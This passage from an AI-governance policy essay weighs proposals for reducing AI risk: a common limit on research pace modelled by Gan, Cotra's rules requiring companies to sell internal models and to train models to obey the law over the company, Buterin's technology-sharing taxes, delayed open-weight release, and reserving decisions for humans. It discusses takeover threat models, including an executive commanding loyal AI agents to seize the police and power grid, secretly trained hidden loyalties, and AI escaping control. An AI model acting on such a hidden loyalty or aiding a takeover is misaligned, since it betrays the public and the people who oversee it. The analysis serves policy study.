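| A common limit with no maximum delay | 6% |
| The same, with five times the spending on safety | 4% |

When one company slows down, its two rivals cut the share of computing power they spend on research only from 50% to 35%. Slowing one company achieves about a quarter of what the common rule would, while delaying everyone by a year achieves about 40%, which gives some support to Amodei's hope for an extra year or two.

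A common limit would also have to be strict. If a developer halves its research share from 50% to 25%, it finishes only four months later, in 22 months instead of 18, because its stock of chips keeps growing and its models keep speeding up the work.

These percentages depend on Gan's assumption that full-speed development carries a 75% risk. If it carries 25%, the common rule lowers the risk to about 4%, so it still helps a great deal but prevents fewer disasters. The model also can't measure how well audits catch faults, and good audits could help more than it suggests. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results, so a company couldn't use them to check whether its rivals were holding back.

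The accord also raises a problem for competition policy, because its signatories promised to meet regularly to set standards. Gan thinks the law should treat safety standards and limits on research differently from agreements on prices or output, but accepts that the model does not prove that an exemption would be harmless.

### Cotra's two rules

Cotra would limit what a company can do with a lead, rather than limit its speed. Her first rule requires a company to sell any model it uses internally. A chief executive planning a takeover would then face opponents with access to the same model.

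The rule could also make pacing easier because, unlike Fudenberg and Koh's firms, a company that has to sell its best model can't build a lead in secret. The effect on safety work is less certain. A company might keep a new model from its own researchers until it finished testing the model for public release, or it might rush the tests so its researchers could use the model sooner.

An auditor could check compliance with the first rule by comparing a digital fingerprint of the model running in the company's research cluster with that of the model on sale. But the company could get around the rule by charging $1 million a question, or by arguing that each week's internal version was an unfinished experiment. The law could restrict sales of some models to approved defenders to keep hacking tools from criminals, but then whoever approved the defenders would control access to the strongest AI.

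Her second rule requires companies to train their models to obey the law over the company, and to have internal controls that stop anyone from secretly training them otherwise. If company A's agents obey a judge's order over their chief executive's, his plot to control the police and the power grid fails even if A has no rivals. Unlike with a pause, companies would lose little business by following this rule, since most customers would prefer a supplier that can't betray them.

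Cotra says that a third party would have to verify compliance with both rules. Verifying the second would require the same deep access as searching for a hidden loyalty. The second rule also protects people only as well as the law does. A president who controls the legislature could make his orders legal, and a model that serves customers in fifty countries would need to know which country's law takes priority. The rule also doesn't slow the race or stop companies from replacing people, since racing and replacing people are both legal.

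### Spreading the technology

Buterin returned to the subject in his December 2025 essay "Balance of Power". He argued that large organisations used to lose some of their advantage because departing employees and copied products spread their knowledge, but that a modern software company can let the whole world use its product without giving anyone else control of it.

He therefore wanted governments to force more of this knowledge to spread. His examples included the European Union's common charger standard and bans on contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. He also suggested taxing products more heavily the more their makers kept the technology to themselves, and not at all if they shared it. Developers would gain less from being first, so they would have less reason to rush. Tax officials would have to judge how much a company had shared, and a rich developer might pay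 the tax rather than share.

Gan's model contains an extreme version of this idea, in which every company publishes its research findings immediately. No company could then get ahead, and each would bear all the danger its own research created. The companies would slow to the same pace as under a common rule, without anyone ordering them to. Real companies would publish late and withhold some findings, and foreign rivals would read whatever they published. The model also covers only the danger of AI escaping control, not the danger of people misusing it.

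Misuse is the main objection to releasing open-weight models. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic did not sign a statement supporting them, according to Willison. Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned that people could use such models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, though the company said it had "never advocated for a ban".

A government could try to limit both misuse and the leader's advantage by requiring companies to release each model's parameters after a fixed delay. Defenders would use the delay to prepare. Suppose it is six months. If capability doubles every four months, the leader's newest model is less than three times as capable as the one that everyone can download. If capability doubles every month, the newest model is 64 times as capable, and the released one does little to restrain the leader. Keeping the gap small would then require a shorter delay, at the time when defenders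 most need to prepare.

The technologies that Buterin wants to speed up, such as vaccines, air filters and software that is hard to break into, would make wider access less dangerous. They also don't require rivals to agree, since a hospital that installs better air filters is safer whatever OpenAI or China does. But they don't slow AI development, and people may take years to adopt them, while an attacker can start using a new model the day it is released.

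### Keeping decisions and income for people

None of these rules would stop a careful developer from selling a safe, law-abiding system that replaces most of the workforce. To prevent people from becoming obsolete, a country could legally reserve certain decisions for humans or give everyone a share of the income from AI.

A law that reserves decisions for human officials would have to limit the number of cases per person and give officials the time and independence to say no, as well as require their signature. An official who has to approve 1,000 AI decisions in an eight-hour day has less than 29 seconds for each. An inspector could test whether the law is working by adding some clearly wrong recommendations and counting how many the officials reject.

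Such a law binds all domestic companies equally, so a company that keeps people is protected from domestic rivals that don't. Foreign competitors are harder to deal with. Suppose two countries start with economies of the same size, and one reserves many decisions for people. If that slows its growth from 4% a year to 3%, its rival takes about 72 years to become twice its size. If it slows growth from 15% to 5%, the rival takes less than eight years.

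A country can stay independent without having the largest economy if defence is cheap enough. Developing defensive technology faster would therefore help people keep making their own decisions, as well as keep them safe. A country with a large market could also tax imports from companies that had removed human checks, much as Buterin would tax companies that keep their technology to themselves. A small country that tried this might just lose the imports.

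How much a country loses also depends on which decisions the law reserves for people. It loses little by having people decide whether to go to war, change the constitution or dismiss an AI supplier, because these decisions are rare and can usually wait a few days. It would lose far more by requiring people to approve every insurance claim or delivery route, and this would preserve less of their power. The list of reserved decisions should include changes to the list itself, or a government under foreign pressure could remove the items one at a time.

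Shared ownership should survive foreign competition better, since owners can collect dividends without slowing a company's decisions. A national fund could buy shares abroad, as Norway's does, so its citizens would profit even if foreign AI companies won. But Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, and a country that lived on foreign AI shares could have those frozen too. Dividends alone would also give people no say in the companies' decisions.

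Decisions reserved for people are hardest to keep that way in war, where a few seconds can matter. Yet in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country can inspect the other's command system to confirm compliance, but each has its own reason to comply, because a false alarm in either system could destroy both countries. Countries have no comparable reason to keep people in charge of drones or factories, and one that removes people from those roles might win.
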